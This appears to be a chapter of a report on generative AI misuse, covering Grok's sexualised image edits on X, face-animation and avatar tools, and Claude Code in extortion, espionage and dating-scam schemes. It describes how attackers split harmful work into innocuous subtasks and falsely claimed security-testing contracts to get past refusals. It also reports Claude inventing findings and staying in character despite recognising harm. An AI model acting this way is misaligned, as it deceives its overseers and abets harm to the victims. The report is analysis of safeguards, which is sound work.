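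On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but did not mention the images. On 9 January (some sources say 8 January), X restricted image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that nobody could use the account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Britain and the EU, among others, opened investigations.

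### Counting the images

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that Musk sued in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over eleven days from 29 December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, including 101 that appeared to show children. Each sampled image represents about 231 posted ones, which gives estimated totals of 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

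With a sample this large, chance would shift the first total by only about 30,000 in either direction. The second total is based on 101 images, so the same calculation gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Labelling errors could matter more. Red Hot Cyber reports that CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each picture was photorealistic, whether it was sexualised and how old the person looked. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026) reports an F1 score of 95% for the classifier. F1 combines the share of flagged images that were flagged correctly with the share of images that should have been flagged that the classifier caught.

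A score like that is good enough for a category containing 65% of the images, but not necessarily for one containing 0.5%. If the software wrongly put one in 200 of the other images into the child category, it would produce about 100 false cases, as many as CCDH found. The estimate for children therefore needs human checking, and a CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed". Bouchaud also checked the flagged images by hand, and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire among 20,000 images from a slightly earlier period. That is less than a third of CCDH's rate, but at Grok's volume it would still mean thousands of images.

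According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH's broad definition covers photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, pictures showing sexual fluids, and pictures of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. It would include a picture made for a man who asked to see himself in swimming trunks. CCDH also did not examine the prompts, so the total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of invented people. The number of sexualised images made without consent must be smaller than the estimated three million, but it was probably still very large, since most people tagging Grok did so under somebody else's post.

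Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reached a lower figure in an independent count for The New York Times, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images posted between 31 December and 8 January (41%) were sexualised images of women.

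Most of the gap between 41% and 65% is expected, because CCDH also counted men and children. Bouchaud found that 53% of images showed people in minimal attire and that 81% of those people were women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43% of the total. Three teams using different software thus got similar results, although all relied on automated labels and none could establish consent.

### What the limits changed

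AI Forensics reports that subscribers made 22% of the images before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards. If existing subscribers carried on as before and nobody new signed up, the first limit would have cut the volume by 78%, but subscribers could still make images that undressed people.

The second limit applied to subscribers too. X also promised to block users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever this is illegal, according to Futurism. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January, at or before the time of the announcement. X may have begun filtering before it said so, or subscribers may have been making fewer such requests all along.

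The new restrictions left gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a reporter's tests on photographs of himself, in which Grok removed his clothes free of charge in its app, on its website and through the chat window on X. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters gave Grok a series of prompts. It sometimes sexualised people even after the reporters had explained that the subjects did not consent, which it could not have learned from a photograph.

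Fontana and colleagues measured what was left on the public feed. Between 19 February and 27 March, about 3% of the image conversations they could analyse contained both an explicit request for a sexualised picture of a real person and a picture that met it. They could not retrieve the images for another 1,436 conversations, some of which X may have removed for breaking its rules. If all of those had been abusive, the share would be just under 6%.

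The difference between 65% and 3% does not measure a fall in abuse, because CCDH counted any revealing picture, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where the user had asked for a sexualised one. Their study also has no data from before the limits. It offers a better proxy for consent, because a reviewer read how each user referred to the person in the picture. In 57 of the 1,526 confirmed cases, the user wrote as if they were that person, and in the other 96% the user wrote about somebody else.

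A small number of people made many of the remaining images. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, or about 34 each in the sample alone. By then only subscribers could generate images through the account, so the people responsible were paying X. As at ElevenLabs, having to pay did not deter the most determined users, but suspending the nine accounts would have.

The problem persisted in mid-2026. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* quotes deepfake specialist Henry Ajder as saying that the changes had still not brought Grok up to the standard of other mainstream tools.

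### The model, the button and the audience

Grok could undress people in photographs at least seven months before the button appeared, and specialised undressing apps had done it even earlier, so the ability alone can't explain the surge in images in January. Grok published 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before Musk's posts and 4.4 million in the next nine days, about fourteen times as many.

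Fontana and colleagues explain that putting an image model in a public feed removed steps from this kind of abuse. Previously, an abuser had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the image in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X, the tool and the photographs were in the same place, and Grok posted the image publicly as a reply in the victim's own thread, where her followers could see it.

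For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. The comparison is uneven because videos take more work to make than still pictures, and many of Grok's images showed people in swimwear and nothing more explicit. Still, the difference is so large that it is hard to argue X only gave abusers what they already had.

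The button's effect is much harder to isolate. It launched within days of Musk's post, and the counts cover everything the Grok account published, however it was requested. People could request edits without the button by tagging Grok in a reply, and AI Forensics describes such requests as increasing throughout December. The button may have mattered mainly as publicity, by showing users who would never have thought to ask a chatbot that they could alter other people's pictures. Musk's bikini picture showed this to a far larger audience.

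Because the images on X were public, outsiders could also measure the abuse by counting them. They could not do this for Grok's app and website, where AI Forensics found much more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts. The January limits mostly did not apply to those products.

### How OpenAI's limits held

OpenAI had dealt with this risk before. In 2022, its image generator DALL·E 2 initially rejected uploads of realistic faces. By 2025, the company allowed many edits of real people but prohibited sexual and harassing ones. Evidence on how well those limits worked is mixed.

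Yang and colleagues tested an OpenAI image model through its developer API, using 660 pictures and nine instructions for each. Three of the instructions asked for something harmful, such as adding unsafe elements. OpenAI's system refused 82% of those requests, and Google's Gemini refused 87%. On 200 everyday photographs, which are closer to what an abuser would upload, OpenAI's refusal rate dropped to 69%, while Gemini's was 89%.

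None of the instructions asked the system to undress a real person, so these figures are only a rough guide. OpenAI's system refused every request that used one of the harmful instructions but allowed a third of those that used another, although a moderation tool had rated the two as equally risky. Yang and colleagues suspect that particular words triggered the refusals, which would be worrying because a request to swap a dress for a bikini need not contain any alarming word.

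*Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarises an investigation by WIRED magazine, which found that people had used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of fully clothed women into bikini pictures. They exchanged techniques on Reddit. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026) describes a community devoted to evading AI safety measures, which was later closed for breaking the rules.

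*Controversy Over Elon Musk's Grok* (Devdiscourse, 2026) reports that by February 2026 ChatGPT had declined requests similar to those Grok accepted in the Reuters test. People did get around OpenAI's limits, but they had to search for ways to do it and compare notes. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough on X between 25 December and 1 January. This probably explains part of the difference in scale. Part of the difference may only be apparent, because ChatGPT returns its images in private and nobody outside OpenAI can count them.

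### The record before launch

xAI had made general commitments against this kind of abuse. Its acceptable use policy prohibited the sexualisation of children, as Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported. The company had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, and so had undertaken to identify risks that include intimate images made without consent. These commitments did not address a button for editing other people's photographs. The refusals that followed the reports of May 2025 are better evidence that somebody at xAI understood the specific problem. If so, the company had a restriction that worked at least partly, and it failed or lapsed before the end of the year.

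There is no public record that xAI tested the button for this misuse, and nothing suggests that it delayed or narrowed the release. An outside group had warned the company in August. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that a waiver about explicit material had alarmed members of the team that shaped Grok's responses. They wondered whether xAI would now produce anything that kept users coming back.

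xAI's public account put the responsibility on users. On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk also said he had seen "literally zero" nude images of minors, according to The Quint. Because CCDH counted swimwear, that statement and its estimate of 23,000 could both be true, but the statement doesn't answer the complaint about sexualised images of children. When X announced the second limit, it said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Neither X nor xAI answered The New York Times's questions.

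Users who asked for these pictures were responsible for asking. AI Forensics argues that the provider was also responsible, because nobody had to trick the system and the misuse was therefore foreseeable. Users had already made the same requests of the same chatbot in public in May, which supports the claim that the misuse was foreseeable. The ease of misuse would not be enough on its own, since a product can fail in a simple way that nobody thought of.

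| Check | Record before the button's launch in late December 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Named the misuse? | A ban on sexualising children and a general commitment to identify risks from intimate images; nothing published about this button | Only in general terms |
| Tested for it? | No published attempt to sexualise real people with the button | No public record |
| Working safeguard? | Some refusals after May 2025, but plain requests succeeded in December | No |
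| Changed the release? | Free editing and public results; limits only on 9 and 14 January | No public record of any change |

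## Face animation, avatars and live face swapping

Someone who doubts an edited photograph can ask to see the person on video. Face animation weakens that check because it turns a single photograph into a moving face.

### How software makes a photograph move

Face animation makes the face in a still picture move like a different person in a video, called the *driving video*. Aliaksandr Siarohin and colleagues presented an influential method, the First Order Motion Model, in 2019. It also works on cartoons and on whole bodies doing tai chi. *Low Bandwidth Video-Chat Compression using Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes the model's steps.

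The model finds ten landmarks in the photograph and ten matching ones in a frame of the driving video. It learns, without human labels, which positions are useful for describing movement. From the landmarks it estimates how every part of the photograph has to shift, and it marks the areas that the photograph doesn't show, such as the teeth behind closed lips. A generator then bends the photograph to match and fills in the missing areas. The model repeats this for each frame.

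*First Order Motion Model for Image Animation* (2020) describes the shift near each landmark with a first-order Taylor expansion, a standard way of approximating a complicated curve by a straight line close to one point. In simplified form:

$$T(z) \approx s_k + J_k\,(z - d_k)$$

Here *z* is a point in the new frame, and *T(z)* is the point in the photograph that supplies its colour. Landmark *k* is at *d<sub>k</sub>* in the driving frame and *s<sub>k</sub>* in the photograph. The small matrix *J<sub>k</sub>* describes how the area around the landmark stretches or turns. Suppose the corner of the mouth is at (60, 80) in the driving frame and (55, 84) in the photograph, and nothing stretches or turns. The point (62, 79) in the new frame then takes its colour from (57, 83) in the photograph. The video-chat researchers left out *J<sub>k</sub>* and saw little effect on quality.

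During training, the model tries to rebuild one frame of a video from another frame of the same video, so both show the same person. Customers can instead combine a photograph of one person with the movements of another, and the model works just as well. As with voice cloning, the calculation doesn't take consent into account.

The video-chat project was meant to save bandwidth. A phone can send one picture of the caller and then only the movements of facial landmarks, which the receiving phone uses to redraw the face. If the picture shows somebody else, the caller appears live with that person's face.

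Later systems make the lips follow a recording or a typed script. Microsoft built one, VASA-1, but decided not to release it. Others generate the whole body, the room and the sound. Live face swapping, a related technique, replaces only the face and keeps the performer's own head, body and background.

### Deep Nostalgia

The genealogy company MyHeritage launched Deep Nostalgia in February 2021. Customers uploaded an old family photograph, and 10 to 20 seconds later a face in it could smile, blink and look around. MyHeritage licensed the technology from D-ID, a video company. Esther explains in the company's launch post, *New: Introducing Deep Nostalgia*, that MyHeritage had already recorded the videos that guided the face's movements, mostly with its own employees. Customers could choose among these videos.

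The driving videos contained no speech. MyHeritage said this was to prevent abuse such as deepfake videos of living people, though news coverage sometimes reports the reason as a rumour. The company also put a small icon on each animation and asked customers not to animate living people without permission. The software did not enforce that request, and The Decoder notes that it also worked on current pictures of living people.

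People used Deep Nostalgia more than 100 million times in about a year, by MyHeritage's count, and no well-known fraud involves it. A silent face with a few stock gestures might make a false dating profile more convincing, but a scammer can't use it to ask for money. Leaving out speech probably helped prevent fraud, but the lack of known cases doesn't prove it, since a scammer who wanted a talking face could use another tool.

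The omission lasted a year, until MyHeritage introduced LiveStory in March 2022. LiveStory also used D-ID's technology, and its portraits spoke a script that customers could edit. In the press release, which the genealogy blog Genea-Musings (2022) reproduced, MyHeritage announced a policy against deepfakes, under which LiveStory was for photographs of the dead and customers should never use it on a living person without permission. LiveStory used stock voices, not cloned ones. In *Making Your Ancestors Speak with DeepStory*, MyHeritage's guide to a similar product, Levy tells customers that the photographs must show "only deceased individuals".

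MyHeritage had thus replaced a technical limit with a rule, which is much easier to ignore. In 2024 it also removed the remaining limit, on movement. MyHeritage's *Introducing LiveMemory™* (2024) contrasts the few preset movements of Deep Nostalgia with a new feature that animates the whole photograph in unlimited ways. Commercial pressure was visible from the beginning. In the month Deep Nostalgia launched, a writer at The Decoder called speech the next useful addition.

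### Synthesia's presenters

Synthesia, a British company, sells videos in which a lifelike presenter, or *avatar*, reads whatever the customer types. Companies use the videos for training and marketing. Its stock avatars are copies of actors it paid to be filmed. Synthesia told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that it has for years refused to recreate anyone without their recorded consent.

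In late 2022 two of the stock avatars appeared as newsreaders for "Wolf News", an outlet that probably never existed. *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, a 2023 report by Graphika, which investigates online influence campaigns, attributes the videos to Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese propaganda network. Graphika at first took the presenters for hired actors. A reverse image search then turned up the same two faces in unrelated advertisements in several languages, including one in which the man introduced himself as an avatar. Synthesia's website listed the two avatars under the names Anna and Jason.

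Graphika found only two such videos, and neither had more than 300 views. The scripts contained many grammatical errors. One criticised American policy on gun violence, and the other praised cooperation between China and the United States. The main advantage for the propagandists was the low price. A subscription started at $30 a month, and a video took minutes to make. Within weeks, unidentified people used the same tools for political videos about Burkina Faso.

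Synthesia already had rules against this. Its website said that political content was "not tolerated or approved" and that it screened everything. It also said that it would not offer the software for public use, which is hard to reconcile with a $30 subscription. Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes* reports that four people monitored customers' videos and that propaganda was harder for them to spot than hate speech or explicit material. A call for economic cooperation, read by a man in a suit, looks much like a corporate video. Chief executive Victor Riparbelli accepted full responsibility for the lapse, and the company banned the customers.

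Synthesia's consent rule did not prevent any of this, because the actors had agreed to the use of their faces, though not to these scripts. In 2023 the news site Semafor found the likeness of Dan Dewhirst, an actor who had modelled for Synthesia, in Venezuelan propaganda. According to Futurism, Dewhirst told The Guardian that he may have lost clients. Somebody therefore has to check the script of a stock avatar video as well as the actor's consent.

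The company's later rules deal with this gap. Political content and reports on current events now require an enterprise plan and a custom avatar, according to Synthesia's *Disagreeable content*, and Synthesia verifies the identity of enterprise customers. Verified customers may now make political videos, which the old ban prohibited, but the new rules are probably stricter in practice because a propagandist can no longer use a stranger's face for $30 and must identify an organisation.

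Synthesia checks scripts before it produces a video. Partnership on AI's *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation* describes how hard this is to do at scale when many cases are ambiguous. According to StreamingMeme's *Synthesia partners with Cinder to automate pre-generation AI video moderation*, automated checks rose from 6.56 million items in 2024 to 11.58 million in 2025, while manual reviews fell from 792,586 to 441,086. There was one manual review for every eight automated checks in 2024 and one for every 26 in 2025. Synthesia attributes the fall in manual reviews to better automation. It closed 787 accounts for repeated violations in 2025.

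The best outside evidence comes from the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which tried to make abusive videos with several services. *Synthesia partners with Cinder to scale moderation before a frame renders* (2026) recounts that Synthesia blocked sexual and other deepfakes made without consent, political propaganda, racist content and cryptocurrency scams, while several rivals produced all of them. But RTBF's requests were presumably blatant, unlike the Wolf News scripts.

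### Live face swapping and the Arup fraud

Face swapping reached the public through edited videos, including sexual ones on early deepfake forums, and through joke filters on phones. In 2020 programmers released Avatarify, a free program built on the First Order Motion Model, which let people appear on video calls with a celebrity's face. The results were crude, and the program was meant to amuse colleagues.

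In romance fraud, a swindler courts somebody online under a false identity and later asks for money, often for a supposed investment. Swindlers who used stolen photographs once had to make excuses when a victim asked for a video call. With a live face swap, the swindler can accept the call. In October 2024 the Hong Kong police announced 27 arrests over such a fraud, which had taken about $46 million from men in several parts of Asia. According to the police, members of the group appeared on video calls as attractive women and steered the men towards a fake cryptocurrency platform.

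The $46 million is the total for the whole operation, which also relied on long text conversations and a convincing website. It doesn't show how much the group would have earned without the calls. But the calls addressed the doubt that might have ended the fraud, so their contribution was probably greater than their share of the conversation.

The best-known video fraud is the $25 million case mentioned earlier, which targeted the British engineering firm Arup. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video conference in which the officer and other colleagues seemed to take part, and afterwards made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five bank accounts. The Hong Kong police described the case in February without naming the company.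 Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

The evidence suggests that the fraudsters used prerecorded video, although people often cite the case as a live face swap. A senior police officer said he believed they had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add fake voices. The figures on the screen mostly gave orders and hardly interacted with the employee before the meeting ended. If he is right, voice cloning and some lip movement may have been enough. Neither the recording nor the name of any software is public, so it is impossible to say which company's safeguards failed, if any did.

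The fraud did not need live technology because the supposed speaker was a chief financial officer, whom few employees would interrupt with questions. A recording can pass for a superior who talks and then leaves. It would quickly fail in a romance scam, where the swindler has to reply to the victim.

### Sora 2 and the dead

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, on 30 September 2025, together with an app for sharing the results. Users could put themselves into videos through a feature called *cameo*. They recorded themselves in the app and decided who else could use their likeness.

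OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a safety document released the same day, lists likeness without consent and misleading videos as risks. OpenAI therefore limited the launch to invited users and did not let them upload videos or photographs of real people. The system was supposed to block depictions of any real person who had not opted in through cameo, and to refuse text requests for public figures.

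OpenAI also published test results. Outside testers and the company's own staff looked for ways to produce forbidden content, and OpenAI turned thousands of their prompts into an automated test. The safeguards blocked 98.4% of attempts at sexual content using a person's likeness and wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless requests. Users who are blocked can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.6% chance of getting through, a user would need 43 attempts for an even chance of success. Account bans therefore matter because they limit the number of attempts.

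The system card's published categories are sexual content, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism. It mentions filters for some fraudulent uses but gives no figure for fraud or impersonation. That omission is odd because the product's main novelty was realistic video of real people.

Within days users had filled the app with videos of dead celebrities. Michigan Public (2025) lists Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. Android Authority reports that an OpenAI spokesperson had confirmed to PCMag that the company allowed historical figures. Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her videos of her father. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) quotes OpenAI on the "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. Representatives of the "recently deceased"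 could ask for removal, but OpenAI did not explain how recent a death had to be.

Some Sora 2 videos showed Martin Luther King Jr. using racist and vulgar language. In mid-October OpenAI paused depictions of King at his estate's request and let other estates opt out, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*.

OpenAI had designed its consent process for living people with phones. The dead can't record a cameo, so the company had to choose a default for them, and it chose to allow depictions until somebody objected. The system card doesn't discuss the dead. OpenAI's rules permitted many of the videos, so the failure was in the rules rather than in users breaking them. MyHeritage had assumed the opposite, that a photograph is safer if the person in it has died. This is reasonable for a customer's own great-grandmother, but not for a famous man whose daughter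 can be sent videos of him on Instagram.

The protection for living people also did not always work. In a joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA in October 2025, OpenAI expressed regret that Sora 2 had produced Cranston's voice and likeness without his consent.

OpenAI later relaxed one of its launch limits. Its *Creating with Sora safely* announced that users could upload photographs of family and friends after declaring that they had those people's consent. These videos had especially strict filters and a watermark, but the consent check relied on the same kind of declaration that had failed to stop unauthorised voice cloning. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* dates the note to 23 March 2026.

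The next day OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company cited a shortage of computing power and a narrower focus, so the closure is not evidence that abuse had become unmanageable. The app and website shut on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end of access for outside developers.

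In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* described a plan to bring the model back. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) adds that OpenAI was negotiating with a start-up for film-makers co-founded by Bill Peebles, who had led the Sora project. They had not settled whether the start-up would get the model's weights. If it gets them, it will have to build its own consent checks, because OpenAI's were mostly in the app and the filters around the model.

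### Did Seedance 2.0 derive a voice from a face?

TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) reported an apparently new danger. Pan Tianhong, the founder of a Chinese technology channel, uploaded a photograph of his face to ByteDance's new video model, and it produced speech almost identical to his own.

ByteDance did restrict the tool, but the headline probably misdescribes what happened. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reports that the model also recreated Pan's office and the back of his body from the single photograph, though a picture of his face shows neither. More likely, the model had been trained on Pan's many public videos and recognised him. Testing it on people who have never published a recording would settle this.

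According to Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance stopped users from uploading photographs of real people and gave no explanation. It doesn't appear to have switched off a separate face-to-voice function. Chinese media quoted an employee who spoke of keeping the media environment healthy. When Seedance 2.0 officially launched on 12 February, five days after public testing began, it blocked uploads of celebrities' faces and required users to verify their identity before making videos of themselves.

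If the recognition theory is correct, requiring a consent recording, a safeguard used in voice cloning, is less effective here. The safeguard works because the software needs a recording of the victim. A model that can already imitate a public figure's voice needs only a cue, which may be a photograph, so the developer also has to check the finished video.

### The four checks

| Check | Deep Nostalgia, February 2021 | Synthesia, before Wolf News | Sora 2, September 2025 |
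|---|---|---|---|
| Named the misuse? | Yes: deepfakes of living people | Yes, as political content | Yes for the living; no public record for the dead |
| Tested for it? | No public record | No public record | Yes for sexual and political content; no published result for fraud |
| Working safeguard? | Yes against talking fakes; only a request about living people | Partly: consent for faces, but screening missed the scripts | Partly for the living; no for the dead |
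| Changed the release? | Yes: no speech | Doubtful: stated limits on access, but cheap subscriptions | Yes: invitations and upload limits |

Sora 2 has the fullest record of the three but still drew the loudest complaints, partly because it could do far more than Deep Nostalgia, whose developer had much less to foresee. Another reason is that OpenAI had asked about people who could give or refuse consent, and its published tests would have looked just as good if nobody had thought about people who had died.

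### Whether it helps to leave out a function

Leaving out a function prevents its misuse more reliably than a filter does. OpenAI's filter missed 1.6% of attempts in one category, but MyHeritage built Deep Nostalgia without speech, so no user could make a portrait talk. Most customers lost little by this, since they wanted to see a relative smile.

Leaving out speech may not prevent abuse, because abusers can make a talking face some other way. Whether it does depends on the cost condition. With the invented numbers used earlier, abuse pays as long as an attempt costs less than $8. If the cheapest alternative costs $50 per attempt, leaving out speech prevents the abuse. If a competitor charges $3, the abuser makes $5 per attempt and the omission has no effect on that person. The value of leaving out speech therefore depends on other companies' prices, which have fallen quickly.

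That reasoning applies best to professionals, who compare tools. The surge of requests to Grok suggests that it applies less well to people who abuse whatever tool is at hand. Many people who would never have searched for a specialist tool may be tempted to abuse a product with 100 million uses, so leaving out a feature can still prevent casual abuse after better tools have appeared.

MyHeritage's 2022 decision to add speech is harder to defend than its earlier decision to leave it out. The company had said it left out speech because of the risk of fake videos of living people, and that risk applied just as much to LiveStory, which still accepted photographs of living people. Rivals may have made leaving out speech less useful by then, but that would have been a reason to find another safeguard, such as limiting living people's portraits to silent gestures. Instead, MyHeritage announced a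 policy that depended on customers obeying it.

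## Coding assistants and cybercrime

Early coding assistants suggested the next few lines of a program. Newer ones, called coding agents, carry out whole tasks on a computer, such as finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix. Companies sell them to programmers and system administrators, but criminals have also used them to break into networks, steal data and demand money to keep it private.

### The agent loop

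A coding agent combines a language model with ordinary software that can open files and run commands. The user states a goal. The model reads the relevant files, makes a plan and writes a command. The software runs the command and returns the result, which the model reads before it writes the next one. In symbols,

$$a_t = M(h_t), \qquad o_t = C(a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t + (a_t, o_t)$$

Here *h<sub>t</sub>* is the record so far, which contains the user's instructions and all earlier results. The model *M* turns this record into the next action *a<sub>t</sub>*, the computer *C* returns the outcome *o<sub>t</sub>*, and the software adds both to the record. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as complete or the user stops it.

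The loop is useful because it lets the model correct its mistakes. If a fix to a payroll program fails a test, the loop adds the error message to the record and the model tries something else. The same process works equally well for someone whose first attempt to break into a network has failed.

Looking after a network and breaking into one take many of the same skills. An administrator lists the machines, looks for outdated software, checks which accounts can open which databases, and makes backups. An intruder does much the same on someone else's machines. Companies also hire *penetration testers* to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, so even an intrusion can be legitimate.

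The difference is authorisation, meaning the owner's permission. It usually comes from a contract or a job, but the record *h<sub>t</sub>* contains only what the user supplied and what the computer returned. A model may work out who owns a machine, but it can't tell whether the owner has agreed, and a user can falsely claim permission in one sentence. Coding agents commonly ask the user to approve commands before running them, which helps protect the user from the model's mistakes but doesn't stop a user who intends to harm others.

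### Extortion with Claude Code

Anthropic sells a coding agent called Claude Code. The company's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort money. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data unless victims paid between $75,000 and $500,000, occasionally more.

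A criminal used Claude Code in nearly every stage of an extortion scheme. It looked for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal get into networks, sorted the stolen records, used the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal had told it that the work was security testing under official contracts.

After the intrusions, Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier (a program that sorts activity into categories) for this kind of abuse, and shared technical evidence with other organisations. The published figures are the amounts demanded, so they don't show what the criminal earned. Their only source is Anthropic's report, which news outlets such as The Japan Times relied on.

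Anthropic also described a fraud in which the code was harmless. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false pretences, and their wages were meant to fund the country's weapons programmes. Work on the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of the activity, and general programming another 26%. The workers apparently couldn't do basic technical tasks without help. A filter for malicious code would have flagged little, because the deception was about who was doing the work.

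### The espionage case

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

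The operators posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Anthropic eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained, and over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them.

Anthropic estimates from request volumes and activity patterns that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. If a four-hour run needs ten minutes of attention, one person can in principle supervise 24 runs at once.

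Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Checking reduced the time they saved, but not by much if checking a password takes seconds and finding one takes hours.

### Misuse of Claude by September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven harm areas are cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means secretly collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival.

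Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and novel, and says they "aren't typical misuse". The proportions below therefore describe only the published cases and don't show how common any kind of abuse is.

In most of the cyber operations, Claude carried out or coordinated attacks rather than just answering questions. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, copied login credentials covering more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. But more autonomy did not always mean more harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

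Anthropic also concludes that attackers no longer need to be highly skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks. One of its main examples is a lone French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 organisations and published a service that let users search by name for people linked to a political movement.

This is better evidence that AI saves labour than that it replaces skill. Anthropic can see what somebody asked Claude to do, but not how much that person could have done alone, and the activist may have been a capable programmer. In another case, two of the operators in a Chinese-speaking espionage group were computing students, and one had interned at a security company.

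The evidence that coding assistants reduce the labour needed for attacks is fairly strong. The attacks mostly used familiar methods, but individual operators handled dozens of victims in parallel and completed some break-ins within two or three hours. In Anthropic's economic explanation, which fits the cost condition, autonomy lowers *c* and leaves *V* largely unchanged, so more targets become profitable.

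Some attackers did not pay for Claude. The activist worked for a month entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. This lowered the activist's costs further and reduced the risk of being caught, because the activity appeared under other people's names. Payment and identity checks, which can discourage some misuse of voice cloning, would here identify the customers instead of the attacker.

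Refusals worked best against people who stated their purpose. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was developing malware, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into smaller tasks. The espionage group had exploited the same weakness a year earlier.

The misuse cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Its Fable and Mythos classes, which include its most capable models, appeared in only one case, which involved distillation. Anthropic points to the strong cyber safeguards on these models as an explanation. However, it had also withheld Mythos from the general public, and it can only list the misuse it has detected.

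### Dating apps with invented users

The section on scams centres on a Chinese app studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write messages for invented people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas conversed with at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person. Users got a limited number of messages and paid for more.

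The studio also recruited real people, about one for every three personas. These recruits took video calls and followed users on social media, so that users who had doubts could see a living person. The romance fraudsters in Hong Kong had used face swaps for the same purpose.

According to Anthropic, the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion or role-play app, and neither the payments nor the deception was visible within any conversation. This explains most of the cases in which Claude kept replying, but not all of them. In a few sampled conversations, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning, including when users mentioned serious illness or distress, but stayed in character in its replies. A filter applied to the reasoning could have flagged those cases.

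Anthropic had also seen this use before. In 2025 it had reported on a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for scammers. The studio did the same thing on a much larger scale.

### Phishing pages from website builders

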